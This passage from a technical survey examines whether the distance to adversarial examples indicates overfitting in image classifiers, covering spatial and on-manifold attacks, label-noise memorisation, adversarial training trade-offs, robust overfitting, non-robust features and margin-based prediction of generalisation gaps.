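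Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that shifts and rotations separated the networks best. For the VGG networks, this advantage appears mainly in the straight-line score. Its rank correlation with the gap is 0.93 for the spatial attack and 0.36 for FGSM, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. For the largest drop, the correlations are almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.74. With only eight networks, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative, about one time in 20.

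Ranking the VGG networks by how much accuracy they lost under Gaussian noise gave nearly the reverse of their order by generalisation gap. The network with the smallest gap lost the most accuracy, 53 points, while one with a gap of 42 points lost only 6.

Another possible explanation for the success of the spatial attack is that the regularised networks had been trained on similar perturbations. All of them had been trained on shifted copies of the images, and the regularised VGG networks on rotated copies too. Among the smaller ResNets trained on 5,000 images, the unregularised one had a smaller gap than the regularised one (44 points compared with 49) but a much larger drop (75 points compared with 49). Training on shifted images would explain this difference in the drop, but the size of the gap would not. Such training can't explain the effect of training set size in the table, however,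 because both networks in each pair had the same regularisation.

FGSM is also a weak attack for this purpose. It takes only a single step, and the gradient of the loss can round to zero on correctly classified images, which for most of these networks included almost every training image. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, so an overfitted network can look robust. A minimum-norm attack that uses the raw class scores would have been a better test of whether distances shrank.

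Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tried the spatial attack on networks outside their pool, with less success. LeNet's gap was far larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but its largest drop was bigger on MNIST, at 58 points compared with 52 on CIFAR-10. A shift or rotation may disturb handwritten digits and colour photographs by different amounts, so these scores are a poor way to compare networks trained on different data.

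### Changing the labels instead of the images

*Perturbed Model Validation* (Zhang, Barr and colleagues, 2019) describes another test for overfitting, which changes the training labels but not the images. The researchers flip a share of the labels, retrain the model on the altered data and record its training accuracy, repeating this for shares of up to 50%. The test's result is the slope of training accuracy against the share of flipped labels.

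A model that can memorise anything also fits the flipped labels, so its training accuracy stays at 100% as more labels are flipped, and its slope is zero. A model that learns only the true pattern makes predictions that don't match the flipped labels, so its accuracy falls by one point for each point of flipped labels, a slope of 1 if the minus sign is ignored. A model too simple to learn the pattern has low accuracy throughout and also a small slope. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer the model with the steepest slope.

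The method worked well for choosing the depth of a decision tree, a model that classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions. On a small breast cancer data set, it chose a depth of 3 in all five runs. The usual method, cross-validation, repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. It chose depths of 3, 3, 11, 7 and 9.

But the slope measures a model's capacity to memorise, not the size of its generalisation gap. Decision trees of unlimited depth had a slope of zero on three data sets, although their gaps were 7, 19 and 24 points. On an artificial problem in which one class forms a ring around the other, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) had a slope of only 0.13 but a test accuracy of 100%. Zhang and colleagues count the low slope as a success because the forest's boundary has the wrong shape, but someone who wants accurate predictions has little reason to reject that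 forest.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues' experiments show the same difference. Two regularised VGG networks trained on 5,000 images could not memorise wrong labels. Their slopes were about 1, which should indicate a good fit, but they scored 31 and 42 points lower on new images than on training images.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tried a variant that trains on the flipped labels but measures accuracy on the original ones. A steep slope now suggests overfitting, because a network that has memorised the flipped labels will get those examples wrong when scored on the original labels. For LeNet the slope was 0.03 on MNIST and 1.02 on CIFAR-10, in line with its much larger gap on CIFAR-10. The variant did less well on the VGG networks, where the highest slope, 1.09, came from a network with a gap of only 10 points.

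A more recent extension, *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025), returns to perturbing inputs. It is meant for small medical data sets and adds random noise only to the validation inputs, so it requires no retraining. The paper rejects flipping validation labels because this lowers the measured accuracy of better models more. For example, if 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 86% and one with 75% falls to 70%, which shrinks the difference between them from 20 points to 16. Random noise in the inputs avoids this distortion but, as with Gaussian noise on the VGG networks, it gives little information about the worst case.

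### Attacks on and off the data manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, varied only the amount of training data. They trained the same small convolutional network on between 250 and 40,000 images, five times for each training set size. They then attacked correctly classified test images and recorded the success rate, the share of these images for which the attack changed the network's decision.

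They used two kinds of attack. The ordinary attack follows the gradient for up to 40 steps and may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack works as follows:

1. It represents an image as a short list of numbers, called a latent code, from which a decoder can produce the image.
2. It changes each number in the code by at most 0.3, in the direction that raises the network's loss.
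3. It decodes the altered code into a new image and checks whether the network's decision has changed.

This attack's images all come from the decoder, so they lie on the manifold to the extent that the decoder produces only realistic images. Stutz and colleagues had a perfect decoder for the artificial data set FONTS, because they made its images themselves by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For images of handwritten digits (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), they had to train a decoder for each class.

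As training sets grew and test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, and on FONTS and EMNIST its success rate closely tracked test error. The ordinary attack's success rate hardly changed. For multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, it stayed near 100% whatever the test error. The two attacks differed in the same way with other architectures, with attacks under L2 and with faces. The ordinary attack's success rate was clearly related to test error only for networks that had undergone adversarial training.

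Stutz and colleagues explain the contrast by showing that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. For FONTS, they searched for the image on the manifold closest to each adversarial example, and almost always recovered the original test image. The perturbation therefore points almost directly away from the manifold. This would be expected of a well-trained network, because its loss is low and nearly constant along the manifold, so moving off the manifold raises the loss fastest. More training data corrects the network's mistakes on realistic images but gives it no examples off the manifold. This supports part of the boundary-tilting account, but not the claim that overfitting causes the tilt, because reducing overfitting did not change the success rate of ordinary adversarial examples.

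The result is less conclusive for adversarial distance than for robust accuracy. A perturbation of 0.3 is so large that an attack can succeed on nearly every image whether the typical distance is 0.05 or 0.1, so doubling the distance could leave the success rate almost unchanged. Stutz and colleagues partly address this by also comparing the average size of the successful perturbations on faces, where they again found no relation to test error. But their attack starts from a random perturbation of up to 0.3 and stops as soon as the decision changes, so the measured sizes can be much larger than the true distances. The L2 attacks are better evidence because their success rates were also roughly constant but lower, which made a difference easier to detect.

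Stutz and colleagues' results may therefore differ from those of Pavlitskaya and colleagues, who usually found a larger FGSM drop with less training data, because the two groups measured differently. Stutz and colleagues attacked test images at one fixed perturbation size, while Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked training images and looked for sudden drops. Neither group measured how the smallest successful perturbation changes with the amount of training data.

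### Are on-manifold adversarial examples ordinary errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation. An on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic image that the network misclassifies even though the perturbation hasn't changed its true label, so it would count as a test error if it appeared in a test set.

This is correct for any single example, but the two rates measure different things. Test error is the chance that the network misclassifies one random image, whereas an attack succeeds if the network misclassifies any image within the attacker's reach. If an attacker can choose from 100 variants of an image and the network errs on each independently with a probability of 1%, the attacker succeeds about 63% of the time. Gilmer and colleagues found such a difference with their concentric spheres. A high on-manifold success rate is therefore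 compatible with a tiny test error, and the close relation that Stutz and colleagues observed holds for their networks and data but is not logically necessary.

The argument also depends on the decoder producing realistic images, because a network's mistakes on unrealistic ones are not generalisation errors in the usual sense. The success rate of on-manifold attacks was less closely related to test error for images of clothing, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to decoded images that were not close enough to real errors. For faces, most on-manifold adversarial examples did not look very realistic, but the success rate still fell as generalisation improved.

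The decoder must also preserve the label. If an altered 5 has become a 6, the network should classify it as a 6. Stutz and colleagues guard against this by training a separate decoder for each class. When they used one decoder for all classes, some attacks crossed the true boundary between classes, even after they cut the allowed change in the code from 0.3 to 0.1. The attacks' success rate still followed test error, so the relation doesn't depend entirely on the labels being perfect.

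Stutz and colleagues also tested the link by training networks on on-manifold adversarial examples. If these examples are generalisation errors, learning from them should reduce test error. The training reduced test error substantially on FONTS, especially with few training images, and less on handwritten digits. The benefit largely disappeared on clothing, where the decoder was worse, but returned when the researchers replaced the decoder with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and other simple transformations. With a single decoder for all classes, the training slightly increased test error, as one would expect if some labels were wrong.

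On-manifold distance is therefore a more promising measure of overfitting than ordinary adversarial distance, but it is much harder to use. Training a good decoder takes many realistic images, and anyone who has enough of them can set some aside and measure test error directly.

### Memorised labels

The training sets in these experiments had mostly correct labels. Training on wrong labels tests more directly whether memorisation shortens distances, because a network can fit them only by memorising them. Large networks can often fit wrong labels with little loss of test accuracy, which researchers call benign overfitting. But *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 and not on ImageNet.

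In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) tested whether such overfitting is also harmless to robustness. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one or the other. Then they flipped some labels, trained a network and attacked it with L-infinity perturbations of up to 64/255.

The result depended on the variance of the noise added to the pixels. At a variance of 0.1, the images in each class were so similar that the network could not memorise the flipped labels, and both test error and adversarial error (the share of test images that are misclassified under attack) stayed low. At 0.5, the network memorised all the flipped labels, and test error rose, but adversarial error rose more. The most informative variance was 0.3, where adversarial error climbed rapidly as the network began to memorise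 flipped labels, while test error remained very low.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern on the full MNIST data set and with three large networks on CIFAR-10. As the share of random labels grew, adversarial error rose much faster than test error. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) estimates that, for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the perturbation needed to reach 80% adversarial error fell from about 0.004 with 10% label noise to 0.001 with 70%.

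In the experiment with two digits, Sanyal and colleagues also found that most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class in the network's last hidden layer. The network learned the correct labels first. After 20 training iterations, it classified the correctly labelled images well and had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160, when it had also fitted the wrong labels. This is good evidence that memorisation caused the increase, since the data and the network were the same at both points.

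Memorising wrong labels can shorten the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the data fall into 100 equally common clusters, each with a single true class and radius ρ, and that 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 92,000 training examples, there is a 99% chance that every cluster contains at least one mislabelled example. Any new input is then within 2ρ of a mislabelled point in its own cluster. If the network has fitted that point, it gives the wrong answer there, so the new input has an adversarial example no more than 2ρ away. Test error can still be almost zero, because the network may be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

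Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, and Paleka and Sanyal extend it to any distribution of inputs in a bounded region. Their theorem applies only when there are enough training examples that a large share of new inputs lie near a mislabelled one. For MNIST, with perturbations of 0.2 per pixel, the number required has hundreds of digits, so the theorem can't explain an effect that appears with about 50,000 images.

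Paleka and Sanyal also show that no better theorem of this generality is possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random points are so far apart that a classifier can memorise many wrong labels, each in a tiny region, and still resist small perturbations at nearly all other points. The number of wrong labels can grow as 1.01^d, which is about 19 trillion for d = 3,072 dimensions. Real networks must therefore fit wrong labels in a more damaging way. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a network gives a mislabelled point a narrow region along the data manifold but a much wider one just off it, like the stem and bar of a T. The narrow stem hardly affects test accuracy, but a small perturbation can push many correctly classified inputs into the bar.

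In theoretical work on linear models, too, the harm depends on how a model fits the noise. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear models with more parameters than examples. They prove that the smallest-norm solution that fits noisy data exactly is always vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when it overfits benignly, even if the true relationship is robust. By contrast, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still perform close to the best possible on both ordinary and moderately perturbed data.

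Adversarial training can also limit memorisation in deep networks, though only partly. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 MNIST training images, which should make about 8,100 labels wrong. An ordinary network fitted all the random labels. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them mislabelled, so it still fitted nearly 90% of the wrong labels.

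Paleka and Sanyal also found that human labelling mistakes reduced robustness less than random ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes). They trained networks on versions of these data sets that human annotators had relabelled, with about 9% and 40% of labels wrong, and on the same images with equally many labels changed at random. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images near them, so memorising those labels affects few other inputs. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, so its adversarial distances would have given little sign that about 9% of its training labels were wrong.

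## Experiments that enlarge the distance and measure accuracy

If short distances cause poor generalisation, training methods that lengthen them should raise accuracy on new data. Several methods do lengthen them, but test accuracy on full-sized image sets has usually stayed the same or fallen.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst perturbed copy of each example. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

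min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Training searches for the outer minimum, using an attack to find the inner maximum. For a linear classifier, the attack can be computed exactly, because the worst L-infinity perturbation of size ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example, with weights 3 and 4, an attack with ε = 1 lowers a score of 20 to 13. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation, takes repeated small gradient steps that raise the loss, and pulls the result back within the allowed size after each step.

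Adversarial training increased the mean L2 distance to about 12 times that of a standard network in Siedel and colleagues' measurements. But Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy on unperturbed ("clean") CIFAR-10 images fell as ε, the maximum perturbation size used in training, rose.

| L-infinity ε used in training | Clean test accuracy | Robust accuracy at that ε | Ordinary network's robust accuracy at that ε |
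|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Training on equal parts clean and perturbed images at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a similar trade-off among 18 released ImageNet networks.

A network can lose test accuracy without a larger generalisation gap if it also fits its training images less well. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured both test accuracy and the gap in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a gap of 6.2 percentage points. Their adversarially trained one classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, a gap of 16.3 points. It withstood PGD perturbations of 0.031 on 43.5% of test images, while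 the ordinary network withstood them on none. The network with the larger distances therefore had the larger gap, the opposite of what one would expect if short distances indicated overfitting. Adversarial training also widened the gap slightly on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on a subset of ImageNet, but narrowed it slightly on MNIST.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but that the benefit shrank and then reversed as they added images. They suggest that it acts as data augmentation, supplying varied copies of scarce images. That could improve accuracy even if perturbation distance itself had no effect. Data augmentation could also explain why on-manifold training reduced test error in Stutz and colleagues' experiments.

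### A loss that rewards wide margins

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, enlarged distances without generating adversarial examples. For the correct class y and a rival class i, their loss is

max( 0, γ − (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖ )

The fraction is the same linear estimate of distance that DeepFool uses. The loss is zero once the estimate exceeds a chosen margin γ, and grows as the input gets closer to the boundary or crosses it. Elsayed and colleagues applied this loss to the input and to several hidden layers, and added a small amount of cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

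With full training sets, test accuracy was the same as with cross-entropy alone: 99.4% on MNIST, about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. Unlike MNIST, ImageNet left plenty of room for clean accuracy to improve. The mean estimated distance of CIFAR-10 test images did rise by about 40%, from roughly 70 to 100 on the scale of the paper's plot. The true distance may have grown less, because training with this loss favours a larger estimate. But attacks also became less effective, and ImageNet accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.1 was 44% instead of 33%.

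The margin loss improved accuracy when training data were scarce or badly labelled. With only 68 MNIST images, the best version beat cross-entropy by about 3.7 points. With 80% of MNIST labels changed at random, it reached 96.4%, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, two versions gained between 4 and 10 points.

These gains are weak evidence that adversarial distance matters. On MNIST, networks with a margin at every layer did better than those with a margin only at the input, which suggests that the margins at hidden layers contributed. Elsayed and colleagues also found that adversarial training did not help when the training set was small or had wrong labels. Tsipras and colleagues did find a benefit with small training sets, so the benefit may depend on how the adversarial training is done.

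### A model in which robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable for some data. Their argument uses an artificial problem with four premises:

1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. One strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise.
3. Each of d weak features is Gaussian, with a mean of ηy and a variance of 1, where η is small.
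4. An attacker can change every feature by up to 2η.

If η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time. The average of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. A classifier must therefore use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the average of these features is centred on −0.03y, and a classifier that uses only this average drops to 0.13% accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under any perturbation smaller than 1. The typical L-infinity distance is about 0.03 for the first classifier, which is more accurate on unperturbed data, and 1 for the second.

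Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on a synthetic data distribution they construct, any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The proof considers an attacker who reverses the weak features of inputs whose strong feature is correct. The attacked inputs then have the same distribution as natural inputs of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that labels the attacked inputs correctly mislabels those natural ones. Natural inputs with a wrong strong feature make up only 5% of natural data, but 95% of attacked inputs have a correct strong feature, which gives the ratio of 19.

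This argument doesn't depend on a training set. Even a classifier built from the exact data distribution has short adversarial perturbation distances if it is highly accurate, so overfitting can't be the cause.

One objection is that the attack can change the input's correct label. After an attack on a typical +1 input, the strong feature still favours +1 by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour −1 by about 66 million to 1, so the combined odds are about 3.5 million to 1 in favour of −1. The accurate classifier outputs −1, which is the best prediction for a natural input with those features. Counting this as an error assumes that the attack left the true label unchanged.

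That assumption is reasonable for photographs, because people assign the labels and usually see no difference after a change of 8/255. But then the model describes photographs only if patterns too faint for people to notice carry a lot of information about the class. Yang and colleagues raise the related objection that the two classes in the model overlap, and that the theorem needs a perturbation at least as large as the distance between the class averages in each weak feature. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how far apart real classes are.

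### How far apart real classes are

Yang and colleagues computed the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest distances, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For SVHN and the ImageNet subset, these exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Image set | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual ε in experiments |
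|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the closest class. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual ε. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

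The measurements don't show that a network could learn such a classifier, because the proof assumes complete knowledge of which inputs belong to each class. With only a training set, the same rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. In the earlier example with 1,000-dimensional points and coin-flip labels, points with different labels were also far apart, yet no classifier could predict new labels better than chance. Separation rules out the possibility that the trade-off arises because the classes are too close together, but a network may still reach high accuracy by relying on fragile patterns.

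In Yang and colleagues' experiments, better regularisation reduced the clean accuracy lost in making networks robust. On SVHN, adding dropout to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%, and removed the generalisation gap on clean images. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

### Robust overfitting

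Adversarial training can also overfit in a way that clean accuracy doesn't measure. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a CIFAR-10 network during adversarial training with ε = 8/255. They reduced the learning rate at epoch 100, and shortly afterwards the network's error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2%. After that, in what they call robust overfitting, the loss on attacked training images kept falling while the error rate on attacked test images rose, reaching 51.4% by the end of training.

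As training continued, the share of test images that PGD could not fool within 8/255 fell from 56.8% to 48.6%, while the network became more resistant around its training images. Distance can therefore overfit to the training images, and measuring it only on them would have favoured the final network over the earlier one, which was more robust on new images.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other image sets. Under L-infinity perturbations, robust test error rose from its minimum by 6.6 percentage points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet. Under L2 perturbations, the rise ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet. Changing the size of the network did not prevent these increases.

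Stopping training early was the best simple remedy, and neither weight penalties nor data augmentation alone did better. With early stopping, plain adversarial training achieved a robust error of 43.2%, slightly below the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a method that penalises a network for changing its output under perturbation. The TRADES result had seemed a large improvement on plain adversarial training.

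Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test set, which makes the lowest error look slightly too low. This mild overfitting to the test set can't explain a rise of 8 points, because the sampling error with 10,000 test images is only about half a point.

### How much more data robustness needs

One explanation for robust overfitting is that the training sets are too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, in a simple model, learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of classifier. For linear classifiers, the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy stays constant as the number of features d grows, while the number needed for comparable robust accuracy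 grows in proportion to √d.

The model has two classes with averages θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and every feature has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single training example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy if σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4).

A numerical example shows why robustness takes more training data. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with an average of +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple linear classifier reverses the signs of the training examples in the negative class, then uses the average of all the examples as its weights. With one example, each weight is the true value of ±1 plus that noise. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 features, so accuracy on new data is about 99.99%.

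An attacker can exploit every noisy weight at once. The typical score is about 10,000, but noise inflates the sum of the absolute weights to about 40,700, so the typical L-infinity distance is 0.25. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise to 1 and raises the distance to about 0.86. With unlimited data, the distance would be 1. The noise in the weights becomes small enough with around σ² examples. Since σ can grow like d^(1/4), the number of examples needed can grow like √d.

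Here the short distance comes from fitting noise in a small training set, as in the overfitting account. But test accuracy is almost perfect, so the generalisation gap does not reflect this overfitting. The model also differs from Tsipras and colleagues' model, in which no amount of data would remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

Extra images don't always need labels. Wang and colleagues prove that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap in the Gaussian model. In practice the gains have been moderate. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports robust accuracy of 54.6% for a CIFAR-10 network and 57.6% for the same design in a setting that added 500,000 unlabelled images.

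### Brittle features that generalise

The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model were an assumption. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment to find out whether real networks use anything similar. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it in January 2026 on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, they chose a class at random and used PGD to make a small perturbation that led the network to predict that class.
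3. They labelled the perturbed image with the new class. A picture might still look like a dog but have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The labels in this training set look random to a person, yet the new network classified 62.0% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

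In a second version, the new label was always the class after the original one in a fixed list. The visible object therefore predicted the training label but not the test label, so a network that learned only from visible objects would get almost every test image wrong. The new network still got 33.4% right.

The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the new class. If the perturbation that turned a dog into a "cat" had exploited only a quirk of the first network, a second network could not have learned from it to recognise real cats. Ilyas and colleagues use the term non-robust features for such patterns, which help to predict an image's class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. A network that relies on them can have short adversarial distances and still generalise well. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks,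 since those trained on similar data would learn the same features.

However, 62.0% is well below the 94.1% that Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network achieved. Some adversarial examples also contain no useful features. Also in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran showed how to make perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such images, accuracy on ordinary test images was only 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed list. They call these examples adversarial bugs because the perturbations exploit blind spots of one particular network.

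To find out how common bugs are, the researchers attacked one network and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of four other networks trained from different random seeds. The table counts an example as a likely bug if the change was less than a tenth of the typical difference between real images of the two classes. The table also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

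| L-infinity ε | Robust accuracy, ordinary network | Likely bugs among successful attacks | Robust accuracy, sharpness-aware network | Likely bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Bugs are most common among the smallest perturbations, which determine adversarial distance. Nearly all images have a distance below 3/255 for the ordinary network. Non-robust features may explain why an attack at 8/255 almost always succeeds, but they explain less of the distance.

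Sharpness-aware training reduced the number of bugs but did not make the shared features more robust. The average L-infinity perturbation needed to manipulate those features was 0.013 with or without this training, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

Bugs differ between networks trained on the same data, so they could be accidents of fitting, as in the overfitting account. But Crawford and colleagues did not test whether networks with more bugs have larger generalisation gaps. Their score also relies on networks trained from different seeds learning the same features. If only one network had learned a useful feature, attacks on that feature would count as bugs.

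Another objection is that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust. Ang Li and colleagues argued this in 2023 from results like those of the reverse experiment, in which researchers build a training set from the features of an adversarially trained network and then train a new network on it in the ordinary way. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the new network's robust accuracy at 3/255 was 42.2%, far above the ordinary network's 3.7%. But at 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues reply that the new training set still contains non-robust features. At 8/255, more than 90% of successful attacks on the new network also affected the comparison networks, so few of these attacks were bugs specific to the new network.

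### The accuracy trade-off in 2026

Recent methods have improved both clean and robust accuracy, but only compared with other robust methods. Wang and colleagues still treat the trade-off between the two as an open problem. They looked at training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation below 0.8/255 could fool the network. Using smaller perturbations for these images during adversarial training improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Doing the same for the other images greatly reduced robustness. Part of the loss in clean accuracy therefore seems to come from training for large distances around images where this adds little robustness.

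Their method builds on this finding and also encourages a network's internal representation to change gradually with the input. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was small. With a Wide ResNet, a common large image network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.0% with plain adversarial training to 51.8%, while clean accuracy stayed at 87.5%.

Luo and colleagues say their method breaks the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The method estimates how much a network relies on an image's background and reduces that reliance when the background is misleading. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, it achieved 85.9% clean and 54.6% robust accuracy, compared with 84.0% and 53.1% for its predecessor. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, it achieved 67.1% and 42.9%, compared with 65.9% and 41.7%.

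None of the networks in these comparisons had ordinary training. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet, somewhat deeper than Luo and colleagues' network, reached 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness, but a difference of about 9 points remains.

Robust overfitting no longer explains most of that difference. Under a 10-step PGD attack, Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 61.9% on test images, only 2.9 points lower than on training images, so it failed on about 35% of its training images. Yang and colleagues' older adversarially trained network failed on only about 7% of its training images under a similar attack, but on more than half of its test images. The newer network memorises much less, and its main difficulty is fitting the attacked training images.

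Larger distances can also affect accuracy on data from a different source. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse classifiers whose training data contain a misleading cue, such as a background that usually but not always matches the kind of bird in a photograph. Training on perturbed data can make a classifier rely more on the cue, which lowers accuracy when the background no longer matches the bird. But L-infinity perturbations can have the opposite effect if the cue is only moderately reliable, or if the true feature is easier to learn than the cue.

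## Predicting which trained networks generalise from their distances

Adversarial training deliberately increases distances and usually lowers test accuracy, but distances might still predict generalisation among networks not trained for robustness. To test this, researchers train many networks on the same data with different settings, such as depth, learning rate and regularisation, and stop each one when its training loss is close to zero. They then compute a measure from each network and its training images, such as the mean distance to the decision boundary, and check whether ranking the networks by this measure matches their ranking by test accuracy. Because all the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, ranking them by test accuracy is practically the same as ranking them by generalisation gap.

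The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ordered the same way − pairs ordered the opposite way) / all pairs

Suppose four networks have test accuracies of 90%, 85%, 80% and 70%, and mean distances of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. In five of the six pairs of networks, the more accurate network also has the larger distance. The exception is the pair with the two most accurate networks. The correlation is therefore (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means the distances order pairs no better than chance. Even a perfect correlation would not give the size of any network's generalisation gap, because it only compares networks with one another.

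### Hidden margins

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tried to predict the size of the generalisation gap. They computed the linear estimate of distance that Elsayed and colleagues had built into a training loss, both for the input and for three hidden layers. To make hidden margins comparable between networks, they divided each margin by the square root of the summed variances of its layer's values over the training set.

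Five statistics summarised the margins at each layer: the median, the two quartiles and the two ends of the range after excluding outliers. That gave 20 numbers per network, and a linear regression on their logarithms predicted the generalisation gap. The table shows R² for networks left out of the regression. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the average gap every time.

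| Networks | Range of gaps (percentage points) | R², input and three hidden layers | R², best single hidden layer | R², input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 1 to 35 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 6 to 13.5 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 1 to 75 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

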